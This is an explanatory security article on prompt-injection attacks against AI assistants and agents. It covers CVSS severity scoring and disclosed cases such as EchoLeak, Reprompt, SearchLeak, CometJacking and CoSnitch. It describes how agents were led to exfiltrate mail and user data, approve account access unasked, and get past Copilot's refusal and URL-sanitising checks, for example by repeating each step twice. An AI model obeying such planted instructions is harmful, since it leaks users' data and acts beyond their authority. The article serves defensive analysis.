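# One-click and zero-click attacks on AI assistants and agents

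## How AI assistants act for a user, and how outsiders can instruct them

An AI assistant is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, set up to answer a user's questions. Many assistants can also read the user's documents and messages. An AI agent does all this and also takes actions through tools that send email, fill in web forms or run code. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) reports that function calling, a structured format for a model's requests to other programs, arrived in 2023, and that plugins and shared protocols followed. One such protocol, the Model Context Protocol, lets an agent find available services and request a person's approval for sensitive operations.

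A one-click attack on an AI assistant or agent requires the victim to take exactly one action on something the attacker supplied, such as opening a link. A zero-click attack requires no action on the attacker's material, though the victim may still have to use the assistant normally. Both kinds get the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and the model may then carry them out with the user's access. The severity of an attack depends on its exploitability, meaning how easily and reliably an attacker can carry it out, and its impact, meaning the harm it does when it succeeds.

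### Why a model can take data for instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares language models with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to keep commands separate from values, and the database engine will then never run a value as a command, whatever the value contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. The article gives the example of a recruitment tool whose developer tells the model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model reads both instructions in the same sequence and may act on either.

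Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its user or operator did not intend. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, by analogy with attacks on databases. David C thinks the analogy has become dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for database attacks.

Chat systems wrap each piece of text in a role tag that labels it as coming from the operator, the user, the model or a tool, and developers train the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether the model keeps track of these labels internally. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text in different tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran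 an ordinary conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that the style of the text affected the probes' results far more than its label did. The probes gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags.

Not every planted instruction works. Ye and colleagues also had agents summarise a web page that contained a plain fake command to leak a file, and most of the models obeyed in 0–2% of runs (gpt-oss-20b in 26%). There is disagreement about why the others resisted. They may have recognised the page as outside content, in which case they would ignore new wordings too, or they may only have learned what common attacks look like, in which case they would fail on unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation.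 They cite earlier work in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and their own 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, where success rose from 2% in the group with the least measured role confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

David C expects that developers may never fully eliminate the problem. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) agree in *LLM agents security duality*, but they rely partly on his view, so the two judgements are not fully independent. They attribute the problem to agent software combining sources with very different levels of authority into one context, where the model cannot reliably check who had the right to give instructions.

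### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant, who types something intended to get around its rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Here the attacker does not use the assistant, but puts instructions in content that it reads for someone else, who becomes the victim. The attacker can put the text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant processes the inbox. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it, so the attacker's effort does not grow with the number of victims.

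Greshake and colleagues also described an attack that fits neither form neatly. A user copies a snippet containing the attacker's text from the attacker's website and pastes it into the assistant, so the model receives that text as the user's own message. A prompt link, a web address that carries text into an assistant's input box, has the same result without the pasting. Even a model that tracked role tags perfectly would treat the attacker's text as the user's, because it did come through the user's channel.

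### Whose access the assistant uses

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser returns with every later request. The site treats any request with that token as coming from that person. Session authority is the access an assistant has because the user is already signed in. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), agents that run as browser extensions inherit this access automatically and can act as the user on those sites without reading a stored password. An assistant can also get access through a connector, a link between the assistant and another service, such as email or file storage. After the user authorises the connector once, the assistant can use the service without a new sign-in each time.

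An AI assistant may have a connector to its user's mailbox and a tool that fetches web pages, so the user can ask what a supplier wrote last week and whether the prices match the supplier's site. A stranger can send the user an email that contains a passage phrased as a task. When the user later asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message in the same input sequence as the user's request. If the model treats the passage as part of its task, it can search the mailbox for confidential information and then request a page from the stranger's server, with that information in the web address, which the server records. Sending data to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration.

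Neither ability does much damage alone, because the mailbox holds the text worth stealing and the web tool is the obvious way to send it out. Under David C's rule for impact, which follows from this, a designer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) recounts a disclosure of a real case similar to the example, involving a commercial browser with a built-in agent. A user asked the agent to summarise a public page, and instructions in a comment on that page led it to read a one-time password in the user's signed-in mailbox and post it back to the page.

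Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let callers name its output file. When a caller gave the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler got its permission from one party and its target from another, and nothing checked whether the permission was meant for that use. In the mail example, the user supplies the permission and the stranger picks the target. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and focuses on limiting what they can reach. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. Applied strictly, the rule would be safe but would make the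 assistant much less useful, because the assistant could no longer search the mailbox or fetch pages after opening a stranger's email.

### Four stages, and where the user comes in

Every attack of this kind passes through the stages of delivery, execution, access to data or tools, and effect. A system can require the user to act at any stage.

| Stage | In the mail example | What the user may have to do |
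|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The stranger's text arrives where the assistant will read it | Open a link or paste text; nothing if the text comes by email |
| Execution | The model takes the text for a task and starts on it | Send text that a link has placed in the input box, or make a normal request such as asking for a summary |
| Access to data or tools | The assistant searches the mailbox | Approve the search; nothing if the connector already allows it |
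| Effect | A web request carries the text to the stranger's server | Approve the request or click a link in the answer; nothing if the assistant fetches pages unasked |

The request for a summary is an ordinary-use trigger, meaning a normal request that makes the assistant read the attacker's content. The approvals in the lower rows are confirmation steps, where the system waits for the user's consent before it acts. A user who asks for a summary has no reason to be suspicious, but an approval prompt gives them at least a chance to notice that something is wrong. The disclosed attacks also differ in delivery, since Reprompt needed the victim to open a link and EchoLeak arrived as an email.

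Brodt and colleagues divide these attacks into seven stages, modeled on the "kill chains" that analysts use for malware. One stage is jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its trained refusals, but they note that an attacker can often do without it. For example, a model would routinely search a mailbox for its user, so an attacker's instruction to do so may not require a jailbreak. Another stage is persistence. Many assistants store text about a user in memory and read it again in later conversations, so an attacker who gets an instruction into that memory does not have to deliver it again.

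An attack can take effect without sending anything back to the attacker. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the return channel as a separate component that an attack may lack. An instruction to delete files, for example, does not need one.

### Older attacks on the web and on phones

Attackers on the web have long exploited the access of signed-in users. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. A "site" here means a particular combination of protocol, host name and port. Cross-site request forgery gets around the policy without reading anything. The attacker's page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is signed in, and the browser attaches the cookie as usual. The victim has to visit the attacker's page, often through a link in an email or chat. According to OWASP's *Cross-Site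 Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page from a web security non-profit, the attacker cannot see the response, so these attacks change things, such as a password or delivery address, rather than steal data.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker exploits a site that puts outsiders' text into its pages without first making it harmless, so a visitor's browser runs the text as the site's own code. The University of Wisconsin–Madison course notes *Cross Site Scripting* distinguish two forms. In a reflected attack, the code is in a link that the victim must click. In a persistent, or stored, attack, the code is in the site's database and runs for anyone who opens the affected page.

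Some attacks on phones require no action by the owner. A phone processes some incoming messages before its owner looks at them, and a flaw in the processing code can let an attacker take control of the phone with a specially built message.

A prompt link resembles reflected cross-site scripting, and an instruction planted in a web page resembles stored cross-site scripting. The term "zero-click" means something looser for assistants than for phones. The owner of a phone does nothing in a zero-click attack, whereas the victim of a zero-click attack on an assistant has often just asked it for something.

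### What changes when a model does the obeying

Brodt and colleagues note that script and database injection are deterministic, meaning the same input gives the same result. A prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next, which makes it harder to exploit. But the attacker needs no special syntax and can use any phrasing, or an image or sound recording if the model accepts them, so a filter that blocks known phrases leaves countless alternatives. David C suggests that attackers will probably have to refine their text by trial and error, and that defenders may detect them through the failed tool calls along the way.

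An agent can also read a site's response, which an attacker who forges a cross-site request cannot do, and it can carry data between sites that the browser keeps apart. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this transfer happens in five browsers and web-browsing agents. In each run, the user had the agent do one task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then another on a page that contained the attacker's text. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted private data into the second page. When the paper's results are added up, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did this in about two-thirds of 150 runs.

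The leak rate depended heavily on the page. With GPT-5.4 as its model, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked in 3–42% of runs on imitation Reddit pages, where the attacker could only post something like a comment, and in 81–100% on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker could own the whole page. The pages were mostly synthetic. The attack text was written by hand, and text that the researchers refined automatically generally worked better. When the researchers removed the injected text, the agents carried nothing from the first page to the second.

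Finally, an agent can click a button that a site's security relies on the user to click. The nearest web precedent is clickjacking, in which a disguised page tricks someone into pressing a real button on a real site. Sites defend against clickjacking by refusing to load inside another page's frame, and against request forgery by tying each request to their own form. Hossen points out that neither defence stops an agent, because it opens the real page directly and submits the real form. In his tests, a two-sentence note on a web page, worded as a routine workflow step, led agents to grant a third party access to an account or to register an outside address for the account's billing events. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs without a defence. They did so in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the malicious one.

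Hossen then added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. On a different version of the pages, which openly labelled the parties, the same instruction cut the count to 1 in 10, so a test on that version alone would have made the instruction look like a good defence. His test server required no password or second check to approve access, so the figures apply to services that accept any request made in a signed-in session.

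## What counts as one action, and how severity scores treat it

Opening a link, asking for a summary and approving a payment are each a single action, but some of these take effort for an attacker to bring about and others don't. Attacks can be ranked roughly by what the victim does, and the common severity ratings divide that ranking in different places.

### From doing nothing to doing several things

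In a zero-click attack, the victim does nothing. For example, an agent that sorts its user's inbox on a schedule will read an email from a stranger even while the user is asleep.

Next comes ordinary use, as in the mailbox case that Hossen recounts, where the user only asked for a summary.

At the next level, the user must act once on something the attacker supplied, usually by opening a link. Whether one act is enough depends on the product as much as on the attacker. Some assistants auto-run the text in a prompt link when the page loads. Others pre-fill the input box and wait for the user to press send, so the same link becomes a two-step attack.

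An approval is also one action, but it ranks higher because the system's request may make the user wary. Attacks that need several steps, like the copy-and-paste attack that Greshake and colleagues described, rank highest.

Counting an approval as more user action than a link click is a judgement, and Microsoft made the same one for ordinary software. Its *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a set of example criteria for grading flaws, counts previewing mail or clicking a link in an email as minor user action. Typing in a web address or clicking through a yes/no decision counts as "extensive" action, which can lower a flaw's grade. The aim was to separate attacks that spread quickly from attacks that slow down because each victim has to take part. Any prompt counted as extensive action, regardless of how clear it was or how likely people were to click through it.

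### Two ways of counting to zero

Reports use "zero-click" for the two lowest levels of the scale, and they differ in which user actions they count. Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak in 2025 as a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's work email and files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) describes EchoLeak as needing no user interaction. The security firm Varonis found Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and said it differed from EchoLeak in that the victim did not need to type a prompt.

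Both descriptions are defensible because they count different user actions. EchoLeak needs no action on the attacker's material, but it does need the user to type one prompt, because Copilot had to be answering a question when it read the attacker's email. Reprompt needs one action on the attacker's material and no typed prompt.

Counting acts on the attacker's material is more useful for defence, because it shows what the attacker has to arrange. An attacker using Reprompt must persuade the victim to open a link, and a warning about links might prevent that. An attacker using EchoLeak doesn't have to persuade anyone, but must wait for the victim to ask a question that leads Copilot to the attacker's email, so a warning about suspicious links wouldn't help.

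The word still covers attacks that differ in reach. An attack on an unattended agent can reach every user of that agent within minutes, while one that relies on ordinary use reaches people only when they happen to make the right kind of request.

### The user-interaction weight in CVSS 3.1

Most published severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains. The base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines an impact part with an exploitability part. Version 3.1 calculates exploitability as a product:

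Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Each factor has a few possible values. An attack that works over a network gets 0.85 for Attack Vector, one the attacker can repeat at will gets 0.77 for Attack Complexity, and one that needs no account on the target gets 0.85 for Privileges Required. User Interaction is 0.85 if nobody but the attacker has to take part, and 0.62 if a user must do something first.

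So a required action cuts exploitability by 27%, whether the action is one click, one approval or five separate steps. This can keep a serious attack out of FIRST's Critical band, which starts at 9.0. Unless it also reaches resources under a different security authority, which FIRST calls a change of scope, an attack that needs a user action can score at most 8.8, even if it destroys confidentiality, integrity and availability together. An attack that scores 8.8 under this limit would score 9.8 if it needed no user action.

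The weight of 0.62 comes from a formula fitted to expert judgments and does not mean that 62% of people click. According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), experts on the CVSS committee sorted real flaws into severity levels, and contracted mathematicians then looked for an equation that reproduced the sorting. FIRST's specification gives no reason for the individual constants.

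Mell and colleagues then tested the equation by having 12 committee members compare pairs of flaw types and mark which was worse. The 66 types covered 90% of the flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The published scores differed from the nearest scoring that fitted the combined judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the experts' judgements, but little evidence that those judgements are right about clicks, because the study didn't measure user behaviour.

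Version 3.1 does not handle ordinary use of an assistant well. FIRST's definition of user interaction covers any case where a separate user, or a process that a user started, has to participate. A strict scorer would therefore mark an attack like EchoLeak as requiring interaction, while a scorer who counts only clicks would choose None. FIRST also tells scorers to leave user interaction out of Attack Complexity, so a scorer who chooses None has nowhere to record that the victim must ask a question first.

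### Which CVSS 4.0 value fits a clicked link

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) splits the old "Required" value into Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction that does not override any protection. Active covers deliberate interaction with the system and the attacker's payload, or an act that defeats a protection, such as accepting a security warning. None means that no human other than the attacker has to interact with the system.

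Ordinary use falls fairly clearly under Passive. FIRST's example is a visitor to a website that someone has altered to display malicious content, which covers most stored cross-site scripting. A user who asks for a summary of a poisoned page is in much the same position, so many attacks that reports call zero-click would not qualify for None.

A clicked link is harder to classify. FIRST lists reflected cross-site scripting, the older attack most similar to the prompt link, as an example of Active, and clicking a link is deliberate. But FIRST lists most cross-site request forgery as Passive, and that attack often starts with a link too.

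Two commentaries suggest a different test, based on whether the user could have noticed anything wrong. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* uses Passive for interactions that a user can't reasonably identify as part of an attack, and Active for those that an educated user can. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, written about the preview of version 4.0, makes the same distinction and adds that training can reduce Active interactions.

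On this test, a click can be Passive or Active depending on the link. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, in which one click on a link made Copilot search the victim's mail and files and send what it found to the attacker. The link went to a genuine Microsoft address, so a user who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong, which points to Passive. Clicking a link to an unfamiliar domain would be Active.

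FIRST's wording favours Active for both, because it depends on what the user did, not on what they could have known. Active is probably the safer choice for a scorer who wants to match others, but that score would wrongly imply that a more alert user could have avoided SearchLeak.

| What the victim does | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Microsoft's AI severity table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | None (0.85) | None | Critical |
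| Ordinary use of the assistant | Required on a strict reading; None if only clicks count | Passive | Critical if Microsoft counts it as zero-click |
| One act on the attacker's object | Required (0.62) | Active by FIRST's examples; Passive if the user could not have noticed | Important |
| One approval | Required (0.62) | Active | Important |
| Several steps | Required (0.62) | Active | Important |

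The last column gives the severity of a prompt injection that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges.

### SearchLeak: 6.5 or 7.5

SearchLeak received two scores in version 3.1, which differ only in whether the scorer counted the click. Both scorers agreed that the attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs no privileges. They also agreed that it causes a high loss of confidentiality, no loss of integrity or availability, and no change of scope.

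The impact part of the score combines losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Here, high confidentiality loss has the value 0.56 and the other two have the value 0, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56. FIRST's formula multiplies this by 6.42 when scope is unchanged. The remaining steps are the exploitability formula and rounding the final score up to one decimal place.

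| Step | Click required | No click required |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 | 3.595 | 3.595 |
| Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × user interaction | 2.835 | 3.887 |
| Sum | 6.430 | 7.482 |
| Base score, rounded up | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| CVSS rating | Medium | High |

Microsoft gave the lower score, 6.5. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, shows that its number, CVE-2026-42824, was reserved on 30 April. Microsoft published its own record, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. It lists 6.5 as the base score, marks user interaction as required and rates the severity Critical. Microsoft had already fixed the service on its side, so customers had nothing to install.

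The higher score, 7.5, came from the NVD. Its analysts added their own assessment on 8 June with user interaction set to None, according to the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the tracking site CVEFeed. The page gives no reason for that setting. The analysts may have worked from the public description alone, which does not mention a link, because the press did not cover Varonis's findings until a week later. Microsoft's value is the right one under FIRST's definition, because the attack fails if nobody clicks.

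Reporters then disagreed about what the scores were. On 15 June, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gave both figures and attributed each correctly. The Next Web claimed that the NVD entry also showed 6.5, which the change history contradicts, probably because the entry lists Microsoft's score alongside the NVD's own.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a base score of 7.5 and a temporal score of 5.7. A temporal score adjusts the base score for factors that change over time, such as whether working attack code or a fix exists. For SearchLeak, the base score is multiplied by 0.91 × 0.95. This turns a base score of 6.5 into 5.7 but 7.5 into 6.5, so the page combines numbers from two different assessments.

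### Microsoft's Critical label

TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* (2026) reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak "10/10 critical", but Microsoft gave no such number. Microsoft rates severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, and its Critical has no fixed relation to the CVSS band of the same name. Both CVSS scores for SearchLeak are well below 9.0, where the CVSS Critical band starts.

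Microsoft's severity table for AI systems rates a prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, as Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs one or more clicks. Microsoft's August 2023 announcement of the classification, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, tied the severity of these attacks to whether the manipulated output affected people other than the attacker, and did not mention clicks.

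Two other Copilot flaws from 2026 fit the current table. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), one needed no interaction, scored 7.5 and was labeled Critical. The other needed interaction, scored 7.1 and was labeled Important, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). Microsoft itself said SearchLeak needed a click, so under that table it should also have been Important, but Microsoft labeled it Critical despite its lower score of 6.5.

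Microsoft has not explained this in its record. It describes the table as a guideline and says it also considers ease of exploitation, and a single click on a genuine Microsoft link is about as easy as a one-click attack can be. It may also have graded SearchLeak by other rules, since the attack combined a prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw, or the person who chose the label may have disagreed with the person who filled in the vector. Whatever the reason, a reader can't infer from "Critical" alone that a Copilot flaw is zero-click.

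### Automation and the chance of exploitation

Two further measures are meant to indicate how likely attackers are to use a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sorts flaws using a short set of questions. One is whether an attack is "automatable", which roughly means that an attacker can reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation, so that one program could attack many targets without human effort for each. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists CISA's answers for SearchLeak as no known exploitation, not automatable and partial technical impact. Arawa's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) dates CISA's entry to 6 June, before the NVD published its assessment.

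CISA's entry gives no reason for "not automatable", but the obvious one is the required click. The click is the only step an attacker can't automate, since software can write and send a million links and auto-run handles everything afterward. "Not automatable" therefore means that the attack can't spread by itself, and is a much weaker guide to how many people one attacker could reach.

The other measure is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw within the next 30 days. Appaloosa's *CVE-2026-42824* recorded 0.08% for SearchLeak around 10 June. By 21 June, STAR Labs listed 0.50%, higher than the estimates for about 39% of flaws.

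A change to the EPSS model is at least as good an explanation for the sixfold rise as new interest from attackers after the publicity of 15 June. Other flaws unrelated to SearchLeak also jumped on the same day. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-42011* (2026) shows one going from 0.02% to 0.30%, and cvelogic's *CVE-2026-42607* (2026) shows another going from 0.46% to 3.93%. These two cases don't settle the question.

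Neither estimate meant much for SearchLeak, because there were no unpatched customers left to attack. Microsoft had repaired the only copy of the service that mattered before the flaw had a public record.

### What the scores leave out

None of these measures includes an estimate of how often people click. CVSS gives every required action the same weight, Microsoft's AI table has one row for "one or more clicks", and CISA's question has a yes or no answer.

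The scores also don't account well for attacks that work only some of the time. FIRST reserves Low Attack Complexity for attacks that succeed repeatably, which prompt injections often don't. Scorers can't enter a success rate, so they have to choose between Low and High. Choosing High would lower SearchLeak's score from 6.5 to 5.3, a bigger change than the disputed click made.

The choice is debatable because SearchLeak relied on a race condition, a flaw that depends on which of two events happens first. The browser requested an image carrying the stolen data before Copilot's filter had cleaned up the answer. CVSS 4.0 lists race conditions among the circumstances that can make an attack less reliable and records them separately, under Attack Requirements. But The Next Web reports that the filter ran only once the answer was complete, while the browser displayed it piece by piece. If so, an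 attacker would usually win the race, and Low is reasonable.

The judgement about scope can also outweigh the click. Microsoft and the NVD both treated Copilot and the data it leaked as under one security authority. Someone who saw the mailbox as a separate system with its own access rules could argue for a change of scope, and Microsoft's score would then be 7.4 with the click still required. Wider impact matters too. EchoLeak scored 9.3, while a flaw like SearchLeak scores only 7.5 even with no click, so the rest of EchoLeak's score must come from a change of scope or from harm beyond confidentiality.

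Finally, a base score is the same for every victim. SearchLeak could reach whatever the signed-in user could reach, including one-time security codes in the inbox, so the damage would differ greatly between a finance director's click and a new intern's. FIRST's environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score for how much confidentiality matters to it. Under FIRST's formula, without the temporal adjustment, SearchLeak with the click required would score 8.3 for an organisation that rates confidentiality as highly important and 4.7 for one that rates it as unimportant. FIRST leaves the number of customers affected and the money lost out of CVSS entirely.

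## Links that run a prompt in a signed-in assistant

SearchLeak started with a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link contained a prompt that Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. Researchers have found the same weakness in ChatGPT, Perplexity's Comet browser, the consumer version of Copilot, and Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software.

### Why assistants accept text from a web address

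A web address can carry information in named fields called parameters. Search engines put the search terms in a parameter so that people can bookmark or share a search, and the makers of AI assistants copied this for prompts. A help page can link to a ready-made question, and a browser shortcut can pass on whatever the user types. Expert Insights' *Multiple Security Loopholes Could Trick ChatGPT Into Sharing Private Data, Researchers Say* quotes researchers at the security firm Tenable, who say OpenAI created the feature so that users could prompt ChatGPT by opening an address.

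A stranger can do little harm with a link to an ordinary search engine, which only looks up the words in the link. An assistant may treat the same words as a task and carry it out with access to the user's mailbox. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes this problem in Copilot, which followed any instructions in a link parameter that Microsoft meant for plain-language search queries.

With pre-fill, the link only delivers the text, and the user still decides whether to send it. With auto-run, one click does both.

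The link opens the assistant in the user's signed-in session, with their history and connectors available. The model receives the attacker's text with the user's authority, as a message from the user.

A link that runs a prompt in a signed-in assistant is close to cross-site request forgery, which many sites stop by accepting only requests that come from their own forms. Links that only pre-fill the prompt keep a similar check, because nothing happens until the user sends the text from the assistant's own page, but running the prompt automatically removes it.

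Pre-fill protects only users who read the text, and an attacker can write a long passage that opens with an innocent question. But it gives the victim a chance to notice the attack before any data is sent.

### Earlier findings in ChatGPT and Comet

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes the basic flaw in ChatGPT and rates it High. ChatGPT put the text from the link into the input box and submitted it without asking the user to confirm. An attacker could therefore influence the chatbot without waiting for the victim to summarise a poisoned document or page.

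Tenable considered links of this kind the simplest injection method it found in ChatGPT. It grouped seven flaws under the name HackedGPT. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reported that OpenAI had fixed some of them in GPT-5 while others remained.

The security firm LayerX found a more damaging version in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and called it CometJacking. Comet took instructions from the link's address, which could also include a parameter naming a collection of material to consult. LayerX found that if Comet didn't recognise the collection, it read from its memory instead of searching the web, so an attacker could direct it to private data by entering a meaningless value. The link also contained instructions to summarise the data, encode it and send it to the attacker's server.

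According to The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025), the data at risk included email and calendar entries from services the user had connected. LayerX notes that a page could also silently redirect the victim to the crafted address, so the victim might never see a link to Comet. The attack is one-click because the victim has to open a link or page from the attacker, although CyberInsider classes it as zero-click.

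LayerX reported the injection to Perplexity on 27 August 2025 and the data theft the next day. According to CyberInsider, Perplexity saw "no security impact" and marked both reports "not applicable". That verdict doesn't fit a request that a stranger wrote, though it would be reasonable if the user had written it, since users may send their own calendars wherever they like.

### Reprompt: a check that covered only the first request

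According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026. The flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant that Microsoft builds into Windows and Edge. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) credits Tenable and LayerX with the earlier work on query parameters and adds two techniques for getting data out.

The attack began when the victim opened a link to Copilot's real address. Copilot ran the text in the link as if the victim had typed it and pressed Enter. The attack did not require an installed plugin or an authorised connector.

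Varonis then had to get past two safeguards. Copilot usually refused to fetch a web address without a reason, so the researchers presented the fetch as a step in a harmless puzzle. Copilot also removed sensitive data from addresses before fetching them, which would normally stop an attacker from hiding a user's details in an address.

That inspection applied only to the first request. Varonis asked Copilot to perform every step twice and tested this with a made-up secret phrase. Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to save time, which is plausible, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it.

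Varonis got more than one piece of data from a single link by having its own server answer each fetch with a new instruction. In its example, the instructions requested the local time, then the user's location, then everything Copilot had learned about the user, and finally a summary of the last conversation. The attacker sees each answer before choosing the next question, so one who learns the victim's industry can ask about it.

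The link contains only the opening instructions, and the server sends the questions about the user later. A security tool that inspected the link or the first message in the chat therefore could not determine what Copilot would reveal.

The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the assistant's inability to tell a user's instructions from those that arrive in a request. The opening text came through the user's channel, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have accepted it. The later instructions came from a web page, which such a model should treat as mere content. But the opening text had told Copilot to follow the page's instructions, and as far as Copilot could tell, the user had asked for this. An attacker who controls the first message can therefore give any page the user's authority.

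An attacker could take only what Copilot Personal could find out about the user, although Varonis claims that there was no limit to the amount or type of data. The chain could keep running after the victim closed the tab. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

### SearchLeak: three flaws in sequence

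As Varonis wrote, Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis later found the same entry point in Copilot Enterprise Search, which is for businesses. Taler was surprised that the stricter protections for businesses didn't block it.

Enterprise Search is designed to find things in a company's email, meetings and files. It does less than ordinary Copilot chat, but an attacker could still exploit it. The link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox, take the title of an email and write it into the address of an image in its answer.

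Microsoft knew that a model's answer could contain harmful web markup, so Copilot wrapped its output in a code block, which makes a browser display markup as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot did this only once the answer was complete, and the race condition let the browser request the image first.

The browser would still have refused to contact the attacker's server directly, because Microsoft's content security policy for the Copilot page did not allow unknown sites. A website can send the browser such a policy to list the places from which its pages may load images, scripts and other material. Microsoft's policy did allow Bing, its own search engine.

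Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, which Bing's servers then fetch to analyse. The attacker's image address pointed to Bing and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, that included the stolen email title. The browser contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. The policy did not block the second request because it governs only what the browser loads. This is server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a trusted server send requests on their behalf.

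Taler argues that the attack needed all three flaws. Without the prompt link, the attacker could not have put markup into Copilot's answer. If Copilot had neutralised the markup before the browser displayed it, the browser would have shown some odd text and requested nothing. If Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the browser would have blocked the image.

This is convincing for the attack as Taler built it, but the prompt link was the easiest of the three to replace. Closing only the link would have stopped SearchLeak. An attacker who could influence Copilot's answer another way, for example through a poisoned email, could still have used the late wrapping and the Bing detour to get data out.

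In Varonis's published example, the attack took the title of one email. Email titles can be valuable because services often put one-time sign-in codes in them. According to The Next Web, these codes often stay valid for several minutes. An attacker who wanted a code would have to request it for the victim's account and get the victim to click the link before the code expired. Copilot could also search files and meeting notes, which stay useful for longer.

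### CoSnitch: a second parameter and the user's connectors

In December 2025, while Reprompt was still unfixed, Varonis reported another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says the researchers found it by questioning Copilot. They asked how to make a prompt run without the user, and Copilot answered that this was impossible because Microsoft had disabled the relevant features. They kept asking why, and while refusing, Copilot named an undocumented parameter and described how it used to work. The researchers built a link with that parameter, and the prompt ran when the page loaded.

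Models often describe their own software incorrectly, so the working link is much stronger evidence than the conversation. Varonis doesn't explain where Copilot got its information about the parameter.

Varonis's reports also conflict on what the ordinary query parameter does. The Reprompt report says it fills the input box and makes Copilot run the text immediately, and the link printed in that report uses only this parameter. The CoSnitch report says the parameter only fills the box, so the user must press Enter, and that running the prompt automatically requires the undocumented parameter.

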